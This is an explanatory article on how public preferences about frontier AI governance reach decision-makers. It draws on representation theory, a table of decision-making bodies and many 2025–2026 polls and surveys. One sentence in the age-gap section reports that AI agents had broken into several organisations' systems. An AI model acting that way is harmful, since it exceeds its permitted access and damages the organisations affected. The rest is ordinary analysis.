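# Political representation of public preferences about AI governance

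## What political representation means, and who decides about frontier AI

Political representation means making citizens' opinions, interests and perspectives present in public decisions that citizens do not make themselves. Most laws in a democracy are made this way, by a few hundred people whom voters elect. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the companies that develop them, fits this pattern badly. Legislatures and agencies make some of the important decisions about it, but firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind make others, including whether to build a more capable system at all, which no electorate votes on.

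Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) point out in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* that ordinary people will live with the consequences of AI and vote for the politicians who are supposed to regulate it, but that the views of experts and elites have had more attention. Whether the public's wishes reach anyone with power is largely an empirical question, but the evidence is hard to interpret without some idea of what counts as representing a person and who holds the power.

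### Pitkin's senses of representation

Most discussions start from the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, who argued in *The Concept of Representation* (1967) that to represent is to "make present again". Pitkin distinguished several things people mean by this, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* lists as authorisation, accountability, and descriptive, symbolic and substantive representation.

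Authorisation is how someone gains the standing to act for others. A member of the US Congress who votes on an AI bill gained that standing by winning an election. The trustees who choose most of Anthropic's directors gained it under the company's charter. Someone can be properly authorised and still act badly or do nothing useful in the position.

Accountability comes afterwards, when the represented judge what someone did in their name. Jane Mansbridge, another political theorist, distinguishes punishing a representative from making the representative explain. A senator who votes against a popular AI safety bill and loses the next election has been punished. A company that publishes a long document on why it released a risky model has explained itself, but the document's readers have no vote with which to punish it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) applies a stricter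 test from the scholar Mark Bovens, which requires that outsiders have information about the decision, a forum in which to debate it, and the means to pass a judgement with consequences. The company's document meets only the information requirement, and only weakly, because the company is reporting on itself.

Descriptive representatives resemble the people they represent. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes a global citizens' assembly on the speed of AI development. The assembly she describes would reflect humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. Its members would not be elected, so their claim to speak for everyone else would rest on resembling them.

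A symbolic representative stands for a group because the group accepts that person in the role. Suppose a mother whose son came to harm after months of talking to a chatbot testifies before a legislative committee. Other families may see her as standing for them, although they never chose her and she has no vote on the bill. The philosopher Wendy Salkin has described a related process in which the audience chooses the representative. If senators treat an AI executive as speaking for everyone who uses the technology, the executive gains influence as an informal representative, whatever the users think.

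Substantive representation means acting in the interest of the people represented. A state attorney general who sues an AI company over a dangerous product may represent injured teenagers well without resembling them at all. Theorists disagree about what "interest" means. Some equate it with the preferences people express, while others think people can be wrong about their own interests by an objective standard.

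### Delegates and trustees

That disagreement is an old one about how representatives should behave. A delegate does what constituents have asked for, while a trustee does what he or she judges best, and constituents who disagree must wait for the next election.

Edmund Burke gave the trustee view its classic statement in his 1774 *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, after a colleague had said that a member's will should be subservient to that of the voters. Burke answered that lawmaking is a matter of reason and judgement, and asked what sort of reason it could be "in which the determination precedes the discussion". He objected that voters who issue binding instructions decide three hundred miles away from the people who hear the arguments. His point has some force for AI, because legislators may attend technical and classified briefings that their constituents will never hear. The obvious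 objection to the trustee view, raised by James Madison, whom scholars link most closely with the delegate view, is that enlightened statesmen will not always be in charge.

Burke claimed freedom of judgement, but he still answered to Bristol's voters, and he withdrew from the 1780 contest there when defeat looked likely. Some of the people who now exercise a trustee's discretion over AI do not face election. The Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. Altman may be right about the balance, but he is making a judgement about risks to everybody, and Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that nobody elected him to make it.

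In an experiment, *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) gives AI agents instructions to act as almost pure delegates for individual people in a discussion. An agent must voice its person's perspective, keep its own opinions out, and never invent a view for that person or accept a proposal on their behalf. But if the discussion refutes the person's reason for a view, the agent may act a little like a trustee and argue for something else, provided it presents this as what the person might come to think.

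Pitkin thought the delegate and trustee views were each partly right. She argued that representatives must act independently but must not be in lasting conflict with the people they represent. Andrew Rehfeld later split the delegate-trustee distinction into three questions: whose good the representative aims at, whose judgement the representative relies on, and how much the threat of losing office matters. Neither label fits a senator well if she aims at the good of the whole country, defers to a testing laboratory on the dangers of an AI model, and watches the polls closely.

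### Who takes the decisions

Seven kinds of body make most of the important decisions about frontier AI. The table shows who can remove the people in charge of each one and who can bind them, meaning impose a decision on them while they remain in their jobs.

| Decision-maker | What it decides | Who can remove the people in charge | Who can bind them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | What to train and release, and which values to give a model | Directors, and the shareholders or trustees who choose directors | Legislatures, agencies and courts |
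| National executives | Export controls, government purchases, negotiations with companies and other states | Voters; legislatures, by impeachment or a vote of no confidence | Legislatures and courts |
| National legislatures | Statutes, agency budgets, whether to override state law | Voters | Courts; voters directly, in countries with binding national referendums |
| Agencies | Detailed rules, tests, investigations | Usually the president or a minister | Legislatures and courts |
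| US states | State statutes, lawsuits by attorneys general | State voters | Congress and courts; state voters directly, in some states |
| Local councils | Permits for data centres | Local voters | State governments and courts; residents directly, in some places |
| International bodies | Treaties, shared standards, joint statements | Member governments | Member governments |

Of those who decide about frontier AI, the companies are the furthest removed from any electorate. Anthropic's governance is unusually easy to study because the company had to describe it before selling shares to the public. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects and removes the majority of the board. An entity owned by the seven co-founders gets a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including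 the election of the other directors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that a majority of the seven directs that share, so four people can outvote all the other shareholders on those matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as also allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes this design as a way to insulate the company from investors, who might otherwise press for profit over humanity's good. The company is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. But Delaware law lets only shareholders with a large enough stake sue to enforce that duty. Someone who loses a job to the company's product, or is otherwise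 affected by it, can't remove a director or sue the board for balancing these interests badly.

Such a person may have other claims. In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, says product liability, negligence and consumer protection law already apply to AI companies. She notes that judges have let several such cases past their early stages, and argues that executives can be personally liable. When such a case reaches a jury, ordinary citizens make a decision that binds the company. But they make it after the harm, and a verdict on an old product is an imprecise way to influence future ones. The Los Angeles Times column finds the same delay throughout the history of technology. For example, a court in effect ended hydraulic gold mining in California in 1884, after it had wrecked the Sacramento Valley.

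National executives can move faster, as the American one did in 2026. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, report that informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. They want Congress to create a new expert agency. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes a similar complaint about the episode in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, objecting that no specific statute limits the executive here and that it need not publish its reasons. American voters can replace a president every four years, but they will struggle to judge an agreement whose terms they never saw.

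Agencies are one step further removed from voters. Kornbluh (2026) points out in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* that the US government's centre for testing AI models belongs to the Commerce Department. The president picks the secretary who runs that department, so a voter unhappy with the centre's tests has to act through the president or Congress. Members of Congress answer to voters directly, and Congress can bind almost everyone else in the table, including the states, whose AI laws it can override (preemption). American voters cannot pass or repeal a federal law themselves.

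Matsusaka (2025), in *"Congruence" and "Responsiveness" in the Study of Representation*, counts 23 US states in which citizens can force a public vote on a law that the legislature has just passed. Matsusaka's data include 33 contested laws, none of them about AI, and voters rejected 15. To force a vote in California, petitioners have 90 days to gather signatures equal to 5% of the votes at the last election for governor, which as of 2024 meant 546,651. The people who can vote on a law may also be a poor match for the people it affects. Several frontier companies have their headquarters in California, so a rule that the state makes for them may protect a user in Texas or Kenya who has no vote there. A conscientious Californian legislator can represent such outsiders, which Mansbridge calls surrogate representation, but this depends entirely on the legislator's goodwill.

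Local councils have the narrowest remit. They decide whether a company may build a data centre, which houses the computers that train and run models, but they have no say over what the models do. Residents can vote councillors out over noise, water or electricity bills.

International bodies are at the other extreme, with potentially enormous reach but usually no voters. Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane list what can restrain such bodies without elections, including supervision by member states, control of funding, courts, the opinion of peers and concern for reputation. Their list also includes markets, which makes it useful for companies. Most of these pressures come from governments, funders or investors, and the public has influence only through them, if at all. The European Union is a partial exception because its voters elect a parliament that makes law for AI companies and can dismiss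 the Commission, the EU's executive.

### From a preference to a policy

For a person's wish to shape any of these decisions, four things have to happen in turn:

*a person holds a preference → the person expresses it through a channel → a decision-maker hears it → policy changes*

A preference here is a judgement that one rule or arrangement is better than another. A channel is any route to a decision-maker, such as an election, a lobby group, a government consultation or a citizens' assembly. Political scientists often describe a similar chain for elections alone. Powell (2004), in *The Quality of Democracy*, traces it from citizens' preferences through their votes and the selection of policymakers to policy, and lists ways to subvert each stage, from control over information to corruption. A version for AI has to include other channels, since companies hold no public elections.

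Ruth, a hypothetical school bus driver in Tucson, has a daughter who talks to a chatbot for hours a day. Ruth is uneasy about AI but has never compared one rule with another, so she does not yet have a preference for anyone to represent. If she decides that outside experts should test every new model before release, she may have no way to convey that preference, because neither candidate for Congress in her district mentions AI and she learns of a government consultation a week after it closes. Or she writes to her senator, but an aide files the letter under "technology", and the senator, who met three company lobbyists that month, never hears of it. Or the senator reads the letter, agrees and sponsors a bill, but the bill dies in committee. Even if the bill had passed, the agency responsible for carrying it out might have lacked the money to hire any testers.

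Different failures need different remedies. Higher turnout in Tucson, for example, would not help an agency without staff. Ryan (2026), in *A forum on representation and responsiveness in public policy*, explains that the political scientist Christopher Wlezien groups the conditions for success into public demand and policy supply. Demand covers holding and expressing a preference, and supply covers what officials do with it. Louwerse and Andeweg (2020), in *Measuring representation*, note that gaps between citizens and their representatives generally become more likely further along the chain. Some gaps can be found in written records. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) proposes comparing the groups that an AI policy document names with the people who drafted it or testified about it, and checking whether the policy's effects on the public have any route back to the officials responsible.

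A weakness of this chain is that it starts with Ruth's preferences. Constructivist theorists, most prominently Michael Saward, argue that representatives help create the preferences they then claim to represent. If Ruth wants outside testing because a politician or a company's advertisement gave her the idea, the politician or company shaped her preference before it influenced any decision about AI.

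Researchers measure the whole chain in two ways. Congruence is the match, at one moment, between what most people want and what policy is. Responsiveness is a change in policy, or in politicians' attention, that happens because public preferences changed. A government can be responsive and still make policy less congruent. In an example from Matsusaka, the minimum wage is $11 and citizens want $10, but then they change their minds and want $11. If the government responds by adding a dollar, it has followed the change in opinion exactly, but the wage is now $12, a dollar more than citizens want.

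## What counts as a public preference about AI

Researchers have to know what citizens want before they can measure congruence or responsiveness. On the minimum wage, that can be a dollar amount. Pollsters who ask about AI usually get vaguer answers, and headlines about what the public wants often treat moods, opinions and policy preferences as the same thing.

A mood is a general feeling about AI, such as worry or excitement. An opinion is a judgement about one feature of the situation, for instance that companies are developing AI too fast. Neither is a policy preference, because neither compares one rule with another. Many people who share the unease of Ruth, the Tucson bus driver, might reject her preference for outside testing.

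### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

Americans have become more negative about AI. In a Gallup and Bentley University survey reported by Semafor, nearly four in ten adults believed that AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. According to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), the share of Americans who are angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Pew Research Center (2026) asks a typical mood question, which is how people feel about the increased use of AI in daily life. Answers to such questions give legislators little guidance on policy, because an angry person might want a ban, a tax or a guaranteed job.

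In a late September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed about right and 8% thought it too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Those answers are opinions. About 8 in 10 also considered it extremely or very important for the US government to keep AI under human control, which is closer to a preference because it concerns what the government should do, but respondents didn't have to give anything up. About as many said the same of protecting workers, and majorities said it of limiting environmental harm and growing the economy. The lower ratings are more informative. Only about half considered promoting innovation that important, and slightly fewer said so of competing with China.

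Fox News (2026), which uses one Democratic and one Republican polling firm, asked 1,002 registered voters in May whether AI regulation should put protecting the public interest or promoting innovation first. Voters chose the public interest by 80% to 19%, and 77% of Republicans did too. The wording favored that answer, because hardly anyone opposes the public interest, and a person who thinks innovation serves it could reasonably have picked either option. Rutgers University researchers offered a choice between strict regulation because of AI's risks and minimal regulation to promote innovation, and the margin was smaller, 59% to 25%. Majorities chose caution in both polls, but their size depends heavily on the alternative offered.

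### Which generation is more worried?

The AP-NORC and Fox polls appear to contradict each other about age. In the AP-NORC poll, 70% of people under 30 were concerned about how fast AI is developing, compared with 60% of those aged 60 and over (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*). But in Fox's May poll, 69% of voters under 30 called it urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, compared with 84% of those aged 65 and over.

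Pointer writes that the young respondents think the technology "should be slowed", but this treats an opinion about speed as a preference about policy. A 22-year-old can think AI is moving too fast and still doubt that the federal government would improve matters. An earlier Fox poll suggests that some young voters hold both views. Balara (2025) reports in *Voters say go slow on AI development* that under-30s were more likely than over-65s to favour a slower pace. Yet when Fox asked who should oversee AI, younger voters leaned towards letting the industry monitor itself, while over-65s leaned towards Congress.

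The difference between the questions doesn't explain everything, though. Fox News also asked about speed in January 2026, and over-65s were more likely than under-30s to say that the use of AI was moving too quickly. In a YouGov (2026) poll around the start of June, 28% of adults under 45 thought the pace was about right, compared with 18% of older adults. Unlike Fox's January poll, AP-NORC's asked about AI's development rather than its use and included adults who are not registered to vote. It also took place eight months later, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into several organisations' systems. Chance may also have contributed, since a subgroup of 150 people has a sampling error of about eight points either way. These polls do not settle which generation is more worried about speed. Fox's May results on regulation are more consistent, since older voters were also more likely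 than younger ones to put public protection before innovation, by 88% to 66%.

### Who should be responsible?

Voters also seem to change their minds about who should oversee AI. In December 2025 Fox asked them to pick a single overseer, and the technology industry came first with 28%, ahead of state governments (26%), Congress (24%) and the president (11%). About one in ten wanted no regulation. The three government options together drew 61%, so the industry's first place does not show that voters prefer self-regulation.

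In May Fox had voters rate each body separately. The industry led again: 54% thought it should have a great deal of responsibility, against 51% for the federal government and 39% for the states. These figures total 144%, so many voters must have given a great deal of responsibility to more than one body. Voters may also have taken "responsibility" to mean a duty to make safe products, which is compatible with the government writing safety laws and inspecting those products.

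In an October poll for The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026), the University of Georgia asked 1,000 likely voters in the state whether the US government should do more to regulate AI, rather than companies regulating themselves. Nearly seven in ten said it should, including 61% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats. Fox's May poll, by contrast, let respondents favour the industry and the government equally. Julie Durham, a Republican who told the newspaper that "both of them need to be accountable", could have given that answer in Fox's poll and favoured the government in Georgia's without changing her mind.

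Many people may have no view on which level of government should regulate AI. In the early 2026 wave of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states and 33% chose "not sure". Almost none of the voters in Fox's December poll can have been recorded as unsure. If a third of them were also unsure, most of that third must have picked an answer anyway.

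### A choice between whole packages

When a survey asks about each feature separately, respondents can favor all of them. A conjoint experiment makes them choose between packages of randomly combined features. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) describe one in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, with 14,239 respondents in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The survey firm Dynata recruited at least 2,000 adults in each country from its online panels in December 2025.

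Suppose that Ruth takes part. After some general questions, she reads a short passage on AI in policing that gives similar space to benefits and dangers. She then sees two proposals for regulating it, side by side. Each has three attributes, and each attribute has one of two values:

- **Purpose:** to strengthen people's safety against AI harms, or to strengthen technological innovation
- **Who develops the rules:** government authorities, or technology firms
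- **Level:** national, or international

One proposal might combine safety, technology firms and national rules, while the other combines innovation, government and international rules. If Ruth wants both safety and government, she has to decide which matters more, because neither proposal offers both. She picks one proposal and rates each from 1 to 7. She does this for nine pairs in all, three each on policing, the workplace and warfare. Together, the respondents judged 256,302 proposals.

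Because the computer assigned the values at random, safety proposals and innovation proposals were alike, on average, in every other respect. Lundgren and Tallberg could therefore attribute any difference in how often people chose them to their purpose. People chose about 56% of the safety proposals and 44% of the innovation proposals, a gap of 12 percentage points. They favored government over technology firms by only about 3 points, and international rules over national ones by about the same amount.

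Twelve points looks small beside Fox's 80% to 19%, but the two figures measure different things. In about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so Ruth could not have shown a preference for safety even if she had a strong one. If *p* is the share of people who choose safety when the purposes differ, then

*gap = 0.57 × (2p − 1)*

and a gap of 12.5 points, the unrounded estimate, makes *p* about 61%. For the American respondents it comes to about 65%. Safety still wins clearly, but by much less than in Fox's poll, as one would expect when it comes bundled with features that some people dislike.

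The averages hide large differences between countries. The table gives the gap in percentage points for each attribute, with a minus sign where people leaned the other way. An asterisk marks a gap too small to distinguish from zero at the usual 5% threshold.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over technology firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22 | 5 | 3 |
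| Germany | 21 | 6 | 4 |
| United States | 17 | 3 | 0* |
| South Africa | 14 | −3* | 7 |
| Brazil | 9 | −3 | 5 |
| India | 3* | 2* | 5 |
| China | 1* | 10 | −4 |

Lundgren and Tallberg write that citizens in all seven countries put safety first, but this is too strong for India and China, where the weighted estimates fall just short of the threshold. Chinese respondents cared far more about having the government write the rules. Brazilians leaned slightly towards the firms, and Lundgren and Tallberg suggest this may be because people look elsewhere when their state seems poorly equipped to govern a complex technology. International rules lacked majority support in both of the leading AI powers, the United States and China. Americans were evenly split, which agrees with Fox's May poll, in which 51% wanted to coordinate with other countries and 49% wanted to act independently.

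The area of use made less difference than the country. Safety led by 12 to 14 points in all three areas, but views on who should set the rules varied. People had no clear preference between government and firms for workplace rules, and leaned most towards international rules for warfare. People who considered AI risky or unpredictable, or who expected it to affect them badly, preferred safety more strongly. Left-right ideology hardly mattered. Lundgren and Tallberg also asked directly whether AI requires regulation, and agreement averaged 5.3 on a 7-point scale. Agreement rose with age, as did demand for regulation in Fox's May poll.

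Lundgren and Tallberg compared elite with non-elite respondents. They counted people as elite if they were highly educated, had a high income and held a professional or managerial job (1,632 people), and as non-elite if none of these applied (6,446). The preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker among the elite, and the preference for government over firms was 8.6 points stronger. The two groups did not differ significantly on national versus international rules. These differences could matter a great deal for representation, because legislators and company executives mostly belong to the elite group.

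But the evidence is weaker than it looks. Lundgren and Tallberg did not plan the comparison before collecting the data, and they label it exploratory. The comparison also pools the seven countries. High earners made up 48% of the Indian sample and 35% of the Chinese one, but only about 13% of the German, British and American samples, so India and China are probably overrepresented among the elite respondents. Those two countries have the weakest preference for safety, and China has the strongest preference for government. Lundgren and Tallberg describe no adjustment for country, so some of the apparent gap between classes may reflect differences between countries.

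### What falls away when people must rank

Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, tried another way to make Americans choose. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) reports that Forbes Tate Partners surveyed 2,036 people online for Fathom in January and February. Philanthropists fund Fathom, which says it accepts no money from corporations, including AI companies.

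In Fathom's *AI Governance*, respondents first rated twenty principles for a good future with AI, and child safety came top with 90%. They then rated principles that were stated with a drawback, and support barely changed. 87% supported accountability "even if this creates liability risks for companies", and 86% supported trust and verification when verification might slow innovation. Fathom takes this as evidence of a durable mandate, but these drawbacks affect companies or innovation in general, and respondents may not have felt that they were giving up anything themselves. People react differently when they expect to pay. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers a poll in which support for data centres fell as the bill stated in the question rose.

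The last set of questions was harder because respondents had to choose between two competing principles. They preferred ensuring that work keeps its meaning and economic security to letting market forces decide, by 66% to 23%. They preferred shared decision-making to leaving decisions to companies, by 53% to 35%. The narrowest margin was 49% to 41%, in favor of international coordination on artificial general intelligence (AGI, usually meaning AI that can match people at most mental tasks) over full US control of its own path.

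Agreement on AGI can shrink quickly when a question includes a trade-off. With no trade-off mentioned, 83% of respondents supported slowing AGI development until people understand the risks better. Axios reports that 47% supported international cooperation, falling to 34% if it required the United States to cede control. Legislators could accurately cite the same survey to argue for a treaty, using the 83% figure, or against one, using the 34% figure.

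Even on child safety, Fathom's summary reports that respondents split between requiring verification before a product's launch and allowing faster release with monitoring afterwards. A legislature writing a child safety law would face this choice, and the 90% figure doesn't show which option the public prefers. Every job policy Fathom tested won majority support, from retraining (84%) to a public fund that would share AI-generated wealth (71%), and Fathom concludes that people want some intervention more than any particular one.

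People liked the lowest-ranked principles but did not feel strongly about them. Only 36% considered government-built AI infrastructure very important, and 40% said the same of cheaper AI for schools and nonprofits. Americans want someone to make AI safe and hold companies to account, but only 43% considered it very important for communities like theirs to have input into AI decisions.

### Are the answers made up?

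A sceptic could reply that many respondents had no preference until a pollster asked for one. The political scientist Philip Converse made the classic version of this argument in 1964. When interviewers put the same questions to the same Americans some years apart, many people's answers changed as if at random, and Converse inferred that these people had never held a real view. AI seems a likely subject for such answers. In a March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 53% said they knew just some or hardly anything about it. Fewer than a quarter of Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents got three easy factual questions right, one of which was to pick the AI developer from a list that included Anthropic and the shipping company Maersk.

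If people were answering at random, the totals should be steady from one survey to the next, but close to an even split. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked the same question in February–March and June–July 2026, 65% and then 68% thought there was too little regulation of AI. Rutgers University's results show that a preference can also persist when people's confidence in AI changes. The party whose supporters were more confident in AI switched between 2024 and 2026, yet both parties' supporters still favoured strict regulation.

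None of this proves that individuals are consistent, since people who change their minds in opposite directions cancel out in the total. Converse could see those changes because the interviewers interviewed the same people more than once. Shaw, one of Fox's pollsters, comments in Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) that attitudes towards AI regulation "remain fluid".

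Made-up answers should be most common among people who know little or aren't paying attention. When Lundgren and Tallberg excluded the roughly 39% of their respondents who failed a demanding attention test, the preferences became slightly stronger. Respondents who knew more about AI preferred safety about as much as the rest. The order of the topics made no significant difference to the preference for safety.

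The preference for government over technology firms was 3 to 4 points stronger for topics that came second or third than for the topic that came first. Since the overall gap was only about 3 points, respondents can hardly have had a preference when they answered on the first topic. Many may have formed a view during the survey rather than bringing one to it.

Small changes of wording can also change answers substantially. The research firm Diffusion surveyed 1,400 Californians in spring 2025 for the *California AI Compass*, together with the advocacy group TechEquity Collaborative, Lake Research Partners and Voss Strategy. The survey asked how important it is for America to advance AI. Net importance, the share who find it important minus the share who don't, was +20, but it was +35 when the question added "before China does". The added words raised net importance by 41 points among the Californians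 most alarmed by AI but lowered it by 33 points among its keenest supporters. The result is somewhat more credible because it was unwelcome to Diffusion and its partners, who were looking for messages that would build support for regulation. It suggests that opponents could use China to weaken that support.

The effect of mentioning China varies, however. In Fox's December 2025 poll, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to racing ahead of countries like China. Three months later, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked registered voters which was the bigger risk, letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict regulations that might allow a country like China to take the lead. 43% said limited regulation, 33% said strict regulation, and 23% were not sure. Fox offered "careful" development, which sounds like it has no downside, whereas Napolitan linked strict regulation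 to possibly losing the lead.

Californians answered more consistently when they had something concrete to judge. Diffusion told them about software that had automatically begun raising rents after the Los Angeles fires. 70% thought this was a bad thing when the question called the software "artificial intelligence", and 75% did when it said "unrestricted technology", a modest difference for such a loaded phrase. People have a clear opinion of rent increases after a disaster, even though they may have no settled view on America's place in an AI race.

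The objection that respondents make up their answers therefore applies to some findings but not others. The preference for safety over innovation appears in polls by different organisations and under different wordings, and in the American sample it holds even when bundled with other choices. Answers about which body should write the rules, or how much control to share with other countries, depend much more on how the question is asked. A representative who acts as a delegate has fairly clear instructions to be careful but very little guidance on how to do so.

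Many people who want AI regulated give the issue low priority. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, found that 60% of Americans want more regulation of AI but that few name it as a top issue. When Diffusion asked Californians what their leaders should prioritise, 31% chose inflation and 18% chose jobs and the economy. People can still hold a real preference about an issue they give low priority. Few voters would call aircraft safety the most important issue in an election, but they would still rather fly in an inspected plane. However, a politician may lose very few votes by ignoring a preference that voters rank below inflation.

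## Political participation and trust among people who want the same policy

A politician has less reason to act on a preference if the people who hold it do not vote. Two groups can support the same AI law in equal numbers while one registers, votes and writes to legislators more than the other. Legislators can then hear the more active group's reasons for the law and miss the other's. Trust also matters, because people who expect nothing from government may not contact it.

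### Five kinds of Californian

The *California AI Compass* grouped its 1,400 respondents by their attitudes rather than their age, income or party. The researchers surveyed them online between 29 April and 8 May 2025, asking about their values, worldviews, the risks they saw and their feelings about AI. They looked for questions whose answers tended to go together, then ran k-means clustering on the most informative ones. K-means treats each person's answers as a position in space. A program picks a set number of centres, then repeatedly assigns each person to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average position of its members, until the groups stop changing. The researchers had to choose the number of groups themselves. They tried four, five and six, and judged five the most robust and the easiest to interpret.

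*Mapping California's AI Tribes, From Optimists to Alarmed Populists* (Stone, 2025) describes how politically active the groups are. Stone runs Diffusion, the firm behind the survey, so this is a second account of the same survey. The table combines both accounts.

| Segment | Share of adults | Want strong laws | Registered to vote | Think government can fix problems | Civic activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
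| Market Optimists | 14% | 48% | 82% | Least keen on a government role | Low |
| Hopeful Regulators | 23% | 70% | 93% | 76% | High |
| Pragmatic Skeptics | 14% | 81% | 80% | 67% | Fairly low |
| Alarmed Populists | 19% | 82% | 89% | 55% | High |
| Cautiously Disengaged | 30% | 69% | 83% | 58% | Lowest, though the two accounts disagree |

Among Hopeful Regulators, 76% want government to take a direct role in solving problems. This measure is similar to the question about fixing problems but may not be identical.

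Pragmatic Skeptics and Alarmed Populists want strong laws in almost identical numbers. Faith in government is 12 points higher among Pragmatic Skeptics, but their voter registration rate is 9 points lower. A legislator who heard only from registered members of these two segments would hear slightly more than their share from Alarmed Populists, the segment with less faith in government. The pattern doesn't extend to all five segments, because Hopeful Regulators have both the most faith in government and the highest registration rate. Age probably explains much of the difference in registration, since Pragmatic Skeptics are the youngest segment, Alarmed Populists are the oldest, and young Americans generally register at lower rates. Some unregistered adults may also be non-citizens, who cannot register.

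The two groups want laws for different reasons. Pragmatic Skeptics tend to describe AI as a machine, and they worry about jobs, workplace surveillance and unfair prices. Alarmed Populists are more likely to describe it in science-fiction terms, and 96% of them are concerned about its future, although only 41% have ever used a popular chatbot. A legislator who heard mainly from Alarmed Populists would correctly learn that people want strong laws, but might write one that covers runaway machines and omits software that screens job applications.

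Market Optimists and Hopeful Regulators, by contrast, are similar in many ways but disagree about policy. About two-thirds of each group are men, unusually many work in technology, and most are excited about AI (72% and 68%). Yet Hopeful Regulators are 22 percentage points more likely to want strong laws. A pollster who sorted people by sex and occupation might combine the two groups and report that about 62% want strong laws, which describes neither group well. Asking about party would separate many of them, because Market Optimists are the only segment that leans Republican, while most Hopeful Regulators are Democrats.

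### What unequal registration does to the majority

The participation gap looks as if it should distort what legislators hear, but it hardly changes the size of the majority. Multiplying each segment's support for strong laws by its share of the adult population gives

*0.14 × 48 + 0.23 × 70 + 0.14 × 81 + 0.19 × 82 + 0.30 × 69 ≈ 70.4%*

which matches the 70% that the survey found overall. To get the figure for registered voters, one multiplies each segment's share of adults by its registration rate and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. The last column of the table below applies the same method to everyone else, including the few people who were unsure whether they were registered.

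| Segment | Share of all adults | Share of registered voters | Share of everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market Optimists | 14% | 13.4% | 18% |
| Hopeful Regulators | 23% | 24.9% | 11% |
| Pragmatic Skeptics | 14% | 13.0% | 20% |
| Alarmed Populists | 19% | 19.7% | 15% |
| Cautiously Disengaged | 30% | 29.0% | 36% |
| **Want strong laws** | **70.4%** | **70.6%** | **69.7%** |

Support for strong laws is 70.6% among registered voters, only 0.2 points higher than among all adults, because the effects of registration gaps between groups largely cancel out. Market Optimists and Pragmatic Skeptics both register at low rates, but Market Optimists support strong laws far less than average and Pragmatic Skeptics much more. Hopeful Regulators gain the most from unequal registration, but their support for strong laws is almost exactly average.

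This calculation assumes that registered and unregistered members of a segment agree. Even a large disagreement would have a limited effect, because only about 14% of adults are not registered. If half of them wanted strong laws, support among registered voters would have to be about 74% to produce the same overall figure, and if 90% did, about 67%. The *California AI Compass* also gives some regional figures for registered voters alone. Support was 63% around Sacramento, 75% in the San Francisco Bay Area and at least 72% elsewhere, which puts the statewide figure at 71% or a little higher. The assumption therefore seems roughly right.

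Other forms of political participation are more unequal than registration and could have a bigger effect. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of Hopeful Regulators and Alarmed Populists write to a legislator about AI, but only 10% of everyone else does. These two groups make up 42% of adults but would send 68% of the letters. About 73% of the letters would ask for strong laws, which is still close to the share of adults who want them, but the legislator would get a distorted idea of why people want them. Most of the letters would come from people who are excited about AI and want it well governed or from people who find it terrifying. Pragmatic Skeptics, who complain about pay and prices, make up 14% of the population but would send fewer than 8% of the letters.

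There are reasons to be careful with these numbers. An advocacy group helped run the project, and the project's report calls Pragmatic Skeptics and Alarmed Populists "our best bet for building momentum". The only alternative to strong laws in the survey question was trusting companies without government interference, so some people who picked strong laws might have preferred milder ones.

The two smallest segments have roughly 200 members each, so the margin of error on a figure such as 80% is about six points, and weighting probably widens it. The 9-point registration gap between Pragmatic Skeptics and Alarmed Populists is still larger than chance would usually produce. However, the registration rates may be too high, because the researchers added 200 "technology-savvy" respondents, who had to be registered voters and to have taken part in at least two political activities. The weights corrected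 for gender, age, race, region and education, but not for registration.

The researchers also formed the segments partly from people's feelings about AI, so differences in those feelings are unsurprising. K-means will divide people into five segments even if there are no natural gaps in their attitudes. The differences in registration are more informative because the researchers did not use registration to form the segments.

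The two accounts of the project differ on the civic engagement of the Cautiously Disengaged, the largest segment at 30% of adults. According to the report, they have the lowest civic engagement of any segment, and many had taken part in none of the listed activities in the past year. Stone calls them "civically engaged in general, yet disengaged on AI". If Stone is right, they already know how to pressure politicians and might do so quickly once AI affected them personally. Legislators may not hear from them even then if the report is right.

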